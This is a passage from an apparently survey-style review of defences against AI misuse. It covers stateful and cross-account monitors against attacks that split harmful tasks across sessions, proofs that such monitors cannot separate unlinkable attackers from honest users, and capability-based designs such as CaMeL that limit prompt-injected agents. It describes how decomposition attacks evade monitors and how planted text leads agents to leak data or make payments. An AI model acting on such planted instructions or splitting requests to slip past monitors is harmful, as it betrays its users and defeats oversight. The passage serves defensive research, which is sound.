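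The team then checked whether a monitor could distinguish parts of these refused questions from parts of questions that models answer freely. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf filter that judged one request at a time, scored 0.60. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

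The stateful monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. This history raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model. The history therefore seems to help a better judge more.

False alarms remained a serious problem. When one in a hundred of an attacker's requests was harmful and the team set the stateful monitor to catch 90% of cases, 13% of its flags were correct. When requests were judged one at a time, only 1.5% of flags were correct. Across all the mixtures tested, between 81% and 88% of the stateful monitor's flags were wrong. These figures are the share of flags that were mistaken, not the share of honest users who were flagged, although Brown and colleagues label them false positive rates. The design refuses all later requests from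 a flagged user, so most of the people it cut off would be honest.

Even a monitor that sees the complete history may not raise an alarm in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. The monitors it proposes, which judge what the agent does, reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks. But all 17 configurations were poor at raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it carried out the attacker's goal. This timing matters because an alarm before that period interrupts harmless work, while one after it is too late to prevent harm such as data theft.

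### Searching across sessions and accounts

If the company can't rely on accounts, it can search for requests that seem to serve the same purpose. The defence from Liao and colleagues does this in two steps. First, an embedding model turns each request into numbers, which a program compares to find the stored requests most similar to the new one. A second model then processes these requests together, infers the task behind them and classifies the task as harmful or harmless. Ordinary embedding models mostly match texts by topic, and the topics of the ticket questions have little in common, so the team trained a small model to group requests from the same task.

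The test used harmful and harmless tasks that other researchers had already divided into questions, with the questions reworded to make matching harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the second model, the defence caught 49.5% of harmful cases when it retrieved one related question and 76.5% when it retrieved five. With five, about 9% of its flags were wrong. A larger second model, Qwen3 14B, flagged fewer harmless cases but caught only 58.5% of harmful ones. *Magnet* (2026) reports a similar gain from a different system, with a catch rate of 44.6% for a monitor that sees one session at a time and 72.0% for one that also sees the most relevant messages from other sessions, with about 5% of flags wrong.

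These error rates would have very different consequences in a real service, where harmful requests are rare. If half the questions in the test from Liao and colleagues were harmful, the defence flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same defence would flag about 74 harmless requests for every harmful one it received, and 99% of its flags would be wrong.

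The team also hid the test questions among 50,000 real user queries, and the closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. For each test question, they then added five that looked similar but had a different purpose, and the figure fell to 77.2%. Honest users who ask nearly the same thing are therefore a bigger problem for the monitor than the volume of traffic.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built that works across accounts as requests arrive. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

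Researchers tested a new monitor by hiding simulated attack campaigns among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of campaigns and refused 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% while refusing a similar share of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. In a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would mean about 15,000 wrongful refusals daily, and attacks would probably be much rarer than one in a hundred.

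Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months. To the team's surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same text under different accounts. Catching them this way depends on attackers reusing their work, as Lockheed Martin's defence did in 2009. The team accepts that its monitor "does not solve" the problem.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, report better figures for a monitor that uses no account information. On a collection of 3.62 million requests, it caught over 76% of malicious tasks and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. But the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, so they probably included few of the hard cases, in which honest users ask for the same things as attackers.

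### Two worlds with the same record

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper led by the same researcher, focuses on the case where an attacker's requests come through accounts the company can't link. Its model otherwise favors the defender, who has the full record of requests, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each answer would enable someone to do.

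Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, no two of which are enough, and three accounts each ask for one. In one case, a single person controls all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet, and each wants one answer for their own work. The wording, account details, order and timing of the requests are identical in both cases.

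The monitor bases its first decision on the first request and the information it has about that account. Both are the same in the two worlds, so the first decision is too. The record is therefore still the same when the second request arrives, so the second decision is also the same, and so on through the last request. If the monitor decides partly at random, the odds of each decision are still the same in both worlds.

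If the monitor allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in the first world and no harm is done in the second. If it blocks one, it stops the attack in the first world but wrongly refuses an honest user in the second. No rule based on the record can distinguish the two worlds, because they differ only in where the answers went after they left the service.

More sophisticated analysis of the same record doesn't help either. Sun and colleagues prove that anything the service computes from the record, such as a risk score, a summary or the model's draft answer, would also be the same in both worlds. A better AI judge might interpret each request perfectly and still be unable to determine who will combine the answers. The company also doesn't learn from its own decisions, because blocking someone doesn't reveal whether they were an attacker.

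*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a similar limit in a related problem, where several accounts query a model in order to copy it. In its analysis, the alarm threshold depends on how coordinated honest users already look. If a class of students sends near-identical questions before a deadline, for example, an alarm sensitive enough to catch a small group of copiers may also go off for the class.

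### The price in wrongful blocks

According to the two-worlds argument, a defender can stop attacks, but only by also blocking honest users. At the extreme, a service that refuses every request is perfectly safe. Sun and colleagues calculate how many honest users the defender must block.

To stop a task, the defender has to block only one of the pieces it needs, and the cheapest piece is the one that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for the cheapest piece of each task, added up over all the tasks. Let B be the average number of honest requests that the defender is willing to block. If each attacker tries once, and nothing in the record separates attackers from honest users, the lowest attack success rate that the defender can guarantee on every task is

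1 − B/D

or zero once B reaches D. In their data, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of them. A defender who will block only 1%, or about 114 requests, leaves the attacker at least a 94% chance on some task.

The company needs to block far fewer honest requests if accounts help it tell attackers from honest users. Suppose that honest users who want a certain piece always come through familiar accounts, while the attacker comes through a new one. The company can then refuse that piece to newcomers, which stops every attack that makes only one attempt and blocks about 0.8% of honest requests. Sun and colleagues also generated 800 random arrangements between these extremes. With 1% of honest requests blocked, the attacker's success rate was typically 80%, but it ranged from 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of arrangements. A stateful monitor's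 effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the habits of honest users, which the defender doesn't control, and it falls further when the attacker can make repeated attempts.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The same paper tests the theory on 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose, run only on isolated machines. The protected AI service refused each task as a whole but supplied the 365 pieces that the tasks needed. The team produced 11,393 matched requests for these pieces, each with an innocent context and an answer that passed the same software tests as the attacker's. They also used a large set of unrelated requests, mostly from real conversations.

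A usable defence could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The team kept the record fixed and repeatedly changed which of the matched requests counted as the attack, so that a defence could not succeed just by recognising the attacker's wording. One of the ten policies applied no defence, and another, privileged policy had exact information about which piece each request would supply. The table gives the results for single attempts at the 21 tasks in the main evaluation.

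| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Harm filter on the current request | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Groups across accounts, as in Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
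| Judge with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Neutral notes with a separate judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

Every policy either let through more than 97% of attacks or exceeded the cap on matched requests. The running summary did best within the caps, but on a second set of unfamiliar tasks it blocked 65% of the matched requests while stopping nearly all the attacks. Even with new thresholds chosen for those tasks, the best result within the 1% cap was a 96% attack success rate.

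The practical defences could probably do better. Four of them used the same small language model as a judge, and it saw only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the matched requests, those characters contained background text and stopped before the question. Sun and colleagues found this flaw themselves, and when they removed the background text, the judges' scores hardly separated the attacker's requests from the matched ones. The privileged policy is stronger evidence, because it made no mistakes about what a request would supply and still blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests.

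Whether the privileged policy blocks too many harmless requests depends on whom the company counts. Matched requests may be a tiny part of all traffic. In one of the simulations, they made up 0.061% of harmless requests, so the policy would wrongly block only about one harmless request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic lowers the measured rate of wrongful blocking without helping the people who are blocked. Their objection has merit if those people are security engineers who need such code every day. But for knowledge that could help someone cause mass deaths, a company might reasonably refuse a quarter of the honest people who ask for it.

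### Information and limits from outside the record

The researchers also tested a reference policy that knew who would combine the answers. It stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests. A real company can't fully know this, but it can learn some of it from sources other than the request record, or limit attackers in ways that don't require it.

Reliable identity checks make the two worlds look different, because the company can see that three accounts belong to one person. Requiring a deposit or a waiting period for new accounts leaves the worlds looking alike but makes it harder to maintain a large supply of fresh identities. Brown and colleagues argued in 2025 that changing accounts already takes some effort and may itself look unusual. Neither measure helps much when the attacker uses a customer's stolen key, as several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report did.

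Scoped authorisation gives a user access only to the functions that an approved job needs. If a necessary piece is outside that scope, the attacker can't complete the task, however many other answers they collect. The company can also control how answers are used, for instance by running generated code in a restricted environment instead of handing it over, which gives the attacker less opportunity to combine the pieces unobserved. Sun and colleagues list all these measures as outside their theorem but did not test how well any of them works.

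Linking users also reduces privacy, because the company has to keep and search conversations that people may have believed were separate. Liao and colleagues list consent, storage time and access to the histories among the problems to solve first. A monitor that combines unrelated questions can also make an innocent person look guilty. Strict identity checks would shut out people who can't prove who they are, or who have good reasons not to. Even with these checks, one company's records don't include the answers an attacker gets from a competitor or a downloaded model.

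None of these studies measured how common this kind of misuse is. Public collections of conversations don't show which accounts one person controls or who combines the answers, and Liao and colleagues had no access to the private logs that might show this. The benchmark's high success rates therefore apply only to attackers who hide in this way. Many may not bother, since most users in the Talos logs needed only to claim they had permission.

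## Limiting an agent's authority with capability-based security

A monitor has to work out what a request is for, and often it can't. An older approach in computer security avoids this problem by giving a program so little authority that it can do only limited harm, whatever it tries. Since 2025, researchers have been applying this approach to AI agents. They mainly want to protect agents from hijacking, because the organisation that deploys an agent also decides what it can access.

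### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. They also described complete mediation, the rule that a system should check every access to every resource instead of checking once at login.

Ambient authority works against both principles. On an ordinary computer, a program can usually open any file its user can open, just by naming it. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how this can go wrong. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the computer's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change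 that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

A capability prevents this by combining a resource's name with the right to use it. If users had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, this user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler, except that it may take names and instructions from anything it reads. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) measured how much ambient authority contributes to hijacking. They had a team of agents repair small Python programs, in which an orchestrator assigned the work, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code and a verifier reran the tests. The researchers planted an instruction in the project's files or test output that asked for an ordinary-looking action the repair did not need.

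| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Allowed actions chosen for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

The list of forbidden actions is a point mitigation, and it made almost no difference because the planted action wasn't on it. The task-specific list helped more. But the patcher has to edit code, so a list it shares with the runner lets the runner edit code too. The runner also reads the test output, which may contain planted text. CapScope, the system Bouras and colleagues built, lets the runner run tests and nothing else.

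CapScope sets its limits before the agents read any of the project's contents. A model sees only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software then checks the prediction and freezes it. The agents were still easy to fool and proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs. CapScope refused most of those proposals. Runs also took more than twice as long on average (316 seconds against 145), partly because agents kept retrying after a refusal. The experiment used one inexpensive model and five simple repairs, and larger jobs may need permissions that are harder to predict.

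### Narrowing, delegating and revoking a capability

A capability can be very specific. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a banking policy in which permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent can get this permission only for a stated purpose, such as paying a bill, and only if it already has permission to check the balance. A policy engine signs the capability so that nobody can forge or alter it. Before a payment request reaches the bank's software, a separate gateway checks the signature, the time limit and whether the agent has already used the permission.

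The holder of a capability can narrow it, for instance from access to a folder to access to one file, and delegate the narrower version to another agent, but can never widen it. *CAPMAS* (2026) proposes using tokens called macaroons to do this in large groups of agents, where asking a central server to approve every delegation would be slow. An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting whoever issued it. The agent adds a restriction, computes a new signature from the restriction and the old signature, and passes on the new signature but not the old one. The next agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove one, because it can't compute the old signature from the new one.

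Revoking a capability should also cancel every capability derived from it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agent systems queue work, so an agent may start a subtask after the user has cancelled the whole job. Its system checks the full chain of delegation before each action and blocks the action if anyone has revoked any link.

Some systems don't give the agent a token. CapScope keeps its permissions in a table that the model can't see or change. *CapSeal* (2026) applies a similar idea to passwords and keys. The agent can have a secret used on its behalf, but it can't disclose the secret because it never receives it. In one of the cases Anthropic reported in 2026, planted instructions got a company's testing system to disclose the keys it held.

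### How CaMeL emails a file

CaMeL is the best-known design that applies these ideas to hijacking. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, building on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two language models: one that can act but never reads untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but can't act. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how CaMeL works.

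Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the minutes of Monday's meeting to Dana. The privileged model, which makes the plan, receives this request and a description of the available tools. It sees nothing else. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
minutes = find_file("Monday meeting minutes")
address = look_up_contact("Dana")
send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
```

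An interpreter, ordinary software with no language model, then runs the program. It stores the file's contents under the name "minutes", but the privileged model never reads them. If the user had asked for a summary, the program would have passed the file to the quarantined model, which can process text but has no tools.

As the program runs, the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both. The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, although a label describes data and does not itself grant access.

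Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the organisation's policy for that tool. A policy for email might require every recipient to have permission to read everything in the message. Under that policy, the interpreter blocks an email sending Dana the minutes unless Dana has access to them.

Now suppose someone has added a line to the minutes telling the assistant to send the company's accounts to an outsider. The privileged model never reads the line, and the program contains no step that opens the accounts, so the accounts aren't sent and Dana receives the minutes with the added line still in them.

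A vaguer request is harder to protect. If the user asks the assistant to send the minutes to everyone who attended, the addresses have to come from the file. The program uses the quarantined model to extract them, and a line planted in the file could cause that model to add an outsider's address. The program would then try to email the minutes to the outsider. But the label on the address shows that it came from the file, and the outsider has no permission to read the minutes, so the policy blocks the email.

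### Why CaMeL does not need to recognise the attack

In that last case, the planted text fooled the model that read it, but the email still did not go out. The filters and trained models in the red-team tests failed when an attacker found wording that they did not flag as an attack. Better wording does not help the attacker here, because the interpreter allows or blocks the email based on where the address came from and who may read the file.

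Peters-Gill and colleagues call the property that protects the plan "control-flow integrity". Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of actions are possible. Untrusted data can affect which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it can't add a new branch. The check before each tool call is also a shared control against hijacking, because any email that planted text leads the agent to try to send has to pass the same check, whether the text was in a file, a web page or a calendar entry.

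The protection covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that a summary may repeat a planted instruction to a human reader, who may then carry it out. The paper suggests scanning the agent's output for such instructions, but rewording can evade this scan, as it can other content filters.

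CaMeL is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six require that untrusted text read by an agent cannot trigger any consequential action. The simplest lets the agent choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. Another gives each document to a separate model whose answer has a strict format. If the task is to find this month's invoices, each model can answer only yes or no, so a planted instruction can at most cause its own file to be counted as an invoice. A third guards against the user. For example, a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's message into a database search and then deletes the message before writing its reply, so the message can't make it offer a discount.

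These patterns all make the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents probably can't offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

The security of a design like CaMeL's also depends on its implementation. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of secret data, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low, yet CaMeL still treats the variable as public. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, so this kind of leak could recur, revealing one bit each time.

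Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for building agents. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that untrusted data in LLMbda can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly allows it. The one exception is that untrusted data may affect whether the program finishes.

### Filters and structural designs against the same attacker

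The broad adaptive test by Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one adaptive attacker against ten defences, including several of this general type, which limit what an agent can do. The attacker was a program that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write planted text and revised it over six rounds, based only on whether each version worked. It wasn't told which defence it faced. The table gives attack success rates for four of the defences when protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini.

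| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions, plus a model that judges text | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, which checks each tool call against rules made for the task. The attack had some success against DRIFT, perhaps because DRIFT relies partly on a language model to decide whether text conflicts with the user's task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

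CaMeL also blocked more ordinary tasks than any other defense on four of the five models tested. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half and gave much weaker protection. Progent and ROPE, a design that also tracks where data comes from, reduced success by at most seven percentage points.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because this attacker was far weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used, which beat PIGuard 71% of the time. *AutoDojo* has six authors, four of whom also helped to design ROPE. The attacker could change only the wording of its attack, which structural designs should withstand. An attacker with more information might look for a mistake in the policy, such as a source that the organisation has wrongly marked as trusted.

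### What the policy checks cost

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, give CaMeL's early task completion rate as 67%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. According to Garby and colleagues, two succeeded. One involved a payment requested in a document, a type of attack that CaMeL's designers exclude from its scope. The other was arguably not an attack, because the assistant had only quoted a hotel review containing the phrase used to detect a successful attack.

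Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks off and then on, and compared it with Randori, an agent they built in LLMbda. Each agent tried every task three times. The totals in the last column differ because some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
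| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning the checks on stopped the few attacks that had succeeded, but also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. That is a large drop, though 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Other researchers found a similar drop with a different system on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, where policies reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8.

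The checks may still be worth having even though making the plan in advance stopped about 99% of attacks by itself, because that figure depends on which attacks the test includes. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary. Making the plan first rules those actions out. In the other 47, the plan might already contain the action the attacker wanted, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on cases like these.

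Randori did better partly by allowing exceptions. Its plan can "endorse" a particular piece of untrusted data, which permits the agent to use it for a sensitive action. The agent writes these endorsements before it reads anything untrusted, so planted text can't add one. Randori also tries out its plan in a simulated account first, which lets it fix errors without being influenced by real data. Even without endorsements, it completed 26 of 48 tasks on MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18. However, Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

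Policies account for only part of the drop in task completion under CaMeL. The privileged model also has to write its program before any tool returns data, which is hard when the program depends on what a file looks like. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies in teams of agents doing industrial tasks. It reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models may reduce this loss further, but not the loss caused by a policy that forbids what the user has asked for.

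### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, or to do everything on an online to-do list, an untrusted document supplies part of the instruction. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request, so the agent carried out the attack by doing exactly what the user had asked. With endorsements turned off, Randori blocked the attack, but it couldn't do the legitimate task either.

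Ma and colleagues found that agents are most vulnerable when the user leaves the choice of action to a document. They compared these tasks with ones where the user states the whole action, such as a change of address, and ones where the user names the action but leaves a detail, such as the payee, to a document. On GPT-4o mini with no defence, even the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time in the first group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two.

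Filters had particular trouble on tasks where a document determined the agent's action. The adaptive attack beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time on these tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had stated everything. If the user has already told the agent to do what a list contains, a malicious item only needs to look like another item on the list. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% in every group of tasks. But for many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT only let the agent read data, which presumably also stopped it from doing much of what the user wanted.

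An endorsement records that somebody chose to trust the document, so a reviewer can find and question that choice, but it doesn't make the document safe. Tallam and Miller would instead require more approval as the stakes rise. The agent could read low-risk data freely, but it would need a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and stronger approval to send money or email. This works only if people read what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

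### Permissions that outlast their purpose

An agent often needs a permission for only a few minutes but keeps it for the rest of the job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and then make a matching change in another. It needs access to the second file only for that step. If it keeps that access and planted text misleads it an hour later, the attacker can use the access too.

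Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, starts the agent with a small set of permissions and a list of others it may request. When the agent requests the other file, Portico grants temporary access. When the tests for that step pass, Portico withdraws the access and stops offering it to the model. The model can't extend a permission by reporting that it's still needed. A new grant requires an event the model doesn't control, such as a person's approval.

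To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, and the other version allowed all ten. This difference was almost guaranteed, because a system that never revokes permissions will always allow reuse. The more useful finding is that both versions completed the same tasks, so revocation did not stop the agent from finishing its work. Neither result shows how often attackers benefit from leftover permissions in practice.

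A related limitation of CaMeL is that its policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express rules about a whole job, such as requiring the agent to eventually delete a temporary copy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes adding rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events and what must eventually happen.

### Checking each use of a tool

Much of the software for building agents leaves out the check before each action. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three widely used packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular use is authorised. If an agent with a refund tool requests a refund in the correct format,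 the software passes the request on, whatever the amount or recipient.

This makes the agent a confused deputy by default, although developers can add a check. The missing check matters more with cheaper models, which companies may prefer for high-volume work. In a related test, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action 60% of the time when planted text presented it as part of the user's task, compared with 19% for 15 leading models.

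Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, which checks each request against rules the operator has written. The tool must be on the approved list, and details such as the account number must match approved values. The amount must be under a limit, and a payment needs a unique key that prevents it from going through twice. ScopeGate refuses any request that fails a check or causes an error. In one test, an AI attacker received the reason for each refusal and could keep trying for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised requests.

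Simple rules can still contain mistakes. An early version of ScopeGate allowed a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not a number". The software checked whether the amount was above the limit, which is always false for that value. The final version requires the amount to be a number within the permitted range.

A fixed list of approved accounts suits a business that pays the same suppliers each month, but not an assistant whose user may want to pay someone new. AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, checks where the payee's details came from. The payment can go ahead if the user typed them, but AgentCap blocks it if they appear only in an untrusted document. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points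 respectively. Some attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used details that the policy's writers had forgotten to protect. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AgentCap against adaptive attackers.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score whenever it refuses a request. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score with each refusal. After three refusals the score is 0.27, and AgentCap removes all the agent's permissions. A hijacker therefore can't keep probing the policy for gaps, which is the advantage Lohn's learning attackers had over layered defences. But refusals caused by honest mistakes lower the score too. The example policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, and each normal action restores only 1% of the distance to 1. By that formula, a new agent that is refused once would need 79 normal actions before it could make a payment again.

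### Authority passed between agents

Companies increasingly use teams of agents, in which an orchestrator divides the work among specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether protecting each agent separately with CaMeL keeps such a team safe. They asked a team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and another sent messages.

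The attack succeeded even though every agent followed CaMeL's rules. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their original plans, but the orchestrator's message to the notification agent included the summary containing the planted instruction. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model processed the whole message as a trusted request. The model planned an extra step, which emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

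Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a team has more than one agent and at least one of its tools returns untrusted data, then under mild assumptions there is some user request that lets that data influence another agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which can't contain anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to by name but can't read.

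Across five models, each facing 949 attacks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and some models resisted nearly all of them without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 with no protection, so the test is no longer very informative about how well a defence works for the strongest models.

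Multi-CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of another agent's instructions. DelegateGuard, from Tran-Truong and colleagues, limits the authority that one agent can give another. Suppose an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting. The formatting agent may handle the confidential clauses, transform text, and send it only to the user. If an attacker has planted a clause telling the agent to send the text to an outside website, DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because the website isn't on the agent's list of permitted destinations. The agent also can't create a helper with broader permissions than its own.

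Tran-Truong and colleagues planted instructions in 45 test cases. Two AI models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced the share of runs that leaked data from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a simpler broker, about 160 lines of code, that gives each agent a narrower, short-lived token. The broker blocked four scripted threats that a default setup allowed, including a stolen token and a hijacked sub-agent.

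Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that no monitor that checks permissions but not content can stop an agent from leaking data it has permission to send somewhere outsiders can see. For example, a code-review agent with access to details of an unannounced security flaw might include them in a comment on a public website. Removing the permission would prevent this but would also stop the agent from doing its job, so the defender would have to remove the details first or check what the comment says.

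### Whose agent these designs can limit

All these designs depend on a defender running the agent. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and so does *AutoDojo*, which tests only attackers who can plant text. A malicious user writes that trusted request and, when running a downloaded model, can also leave out the policy check. If such a user did keep CaMeL, it would carry out the malicious plan and protect that plan from text planted by anyone else.

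The designs respond differently when an attacker steals an employee's login and gives orders to the company's agent. CaMeL would build its plan from those orders, and AgentCap would accept a payee the attacker typed because the details came from the user. ScopeGate would still refuse an account the operator had not approved. Limits the organisation sets in advance can therefore hold against an impostor, unlike limits derived from the request.

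These designs somewhat narrow the range of tasks a defender's agent can do, but they don't restrict an agent directed by a malicious user. Even if a company makes its email assistant very hard to hijack, an attacker with a general-purpose agent can still look for a stolen password or an unpatched server.

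## How to evaluate a control when the attacker can change route

If a company tests that email assistant and no hijacking succeeds, the result measures only how safe the assistant is, because an attacker may still reach the emails by another route.

Evaluators can measure how often a control blocks one kind of attack, but that rate stays the same when attackers switch to another route, even if the control now provides much less protection. They can estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past a set of safeguards, which is accurate only if they include the route attackers would actually take. They can also set an attacker a goal and record whether the attacker reaches it. This counts success by any route available in the test, but misses routes that exist only outside it.

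### What a refusal rate leaves out

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in a set of jailbreak tests. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

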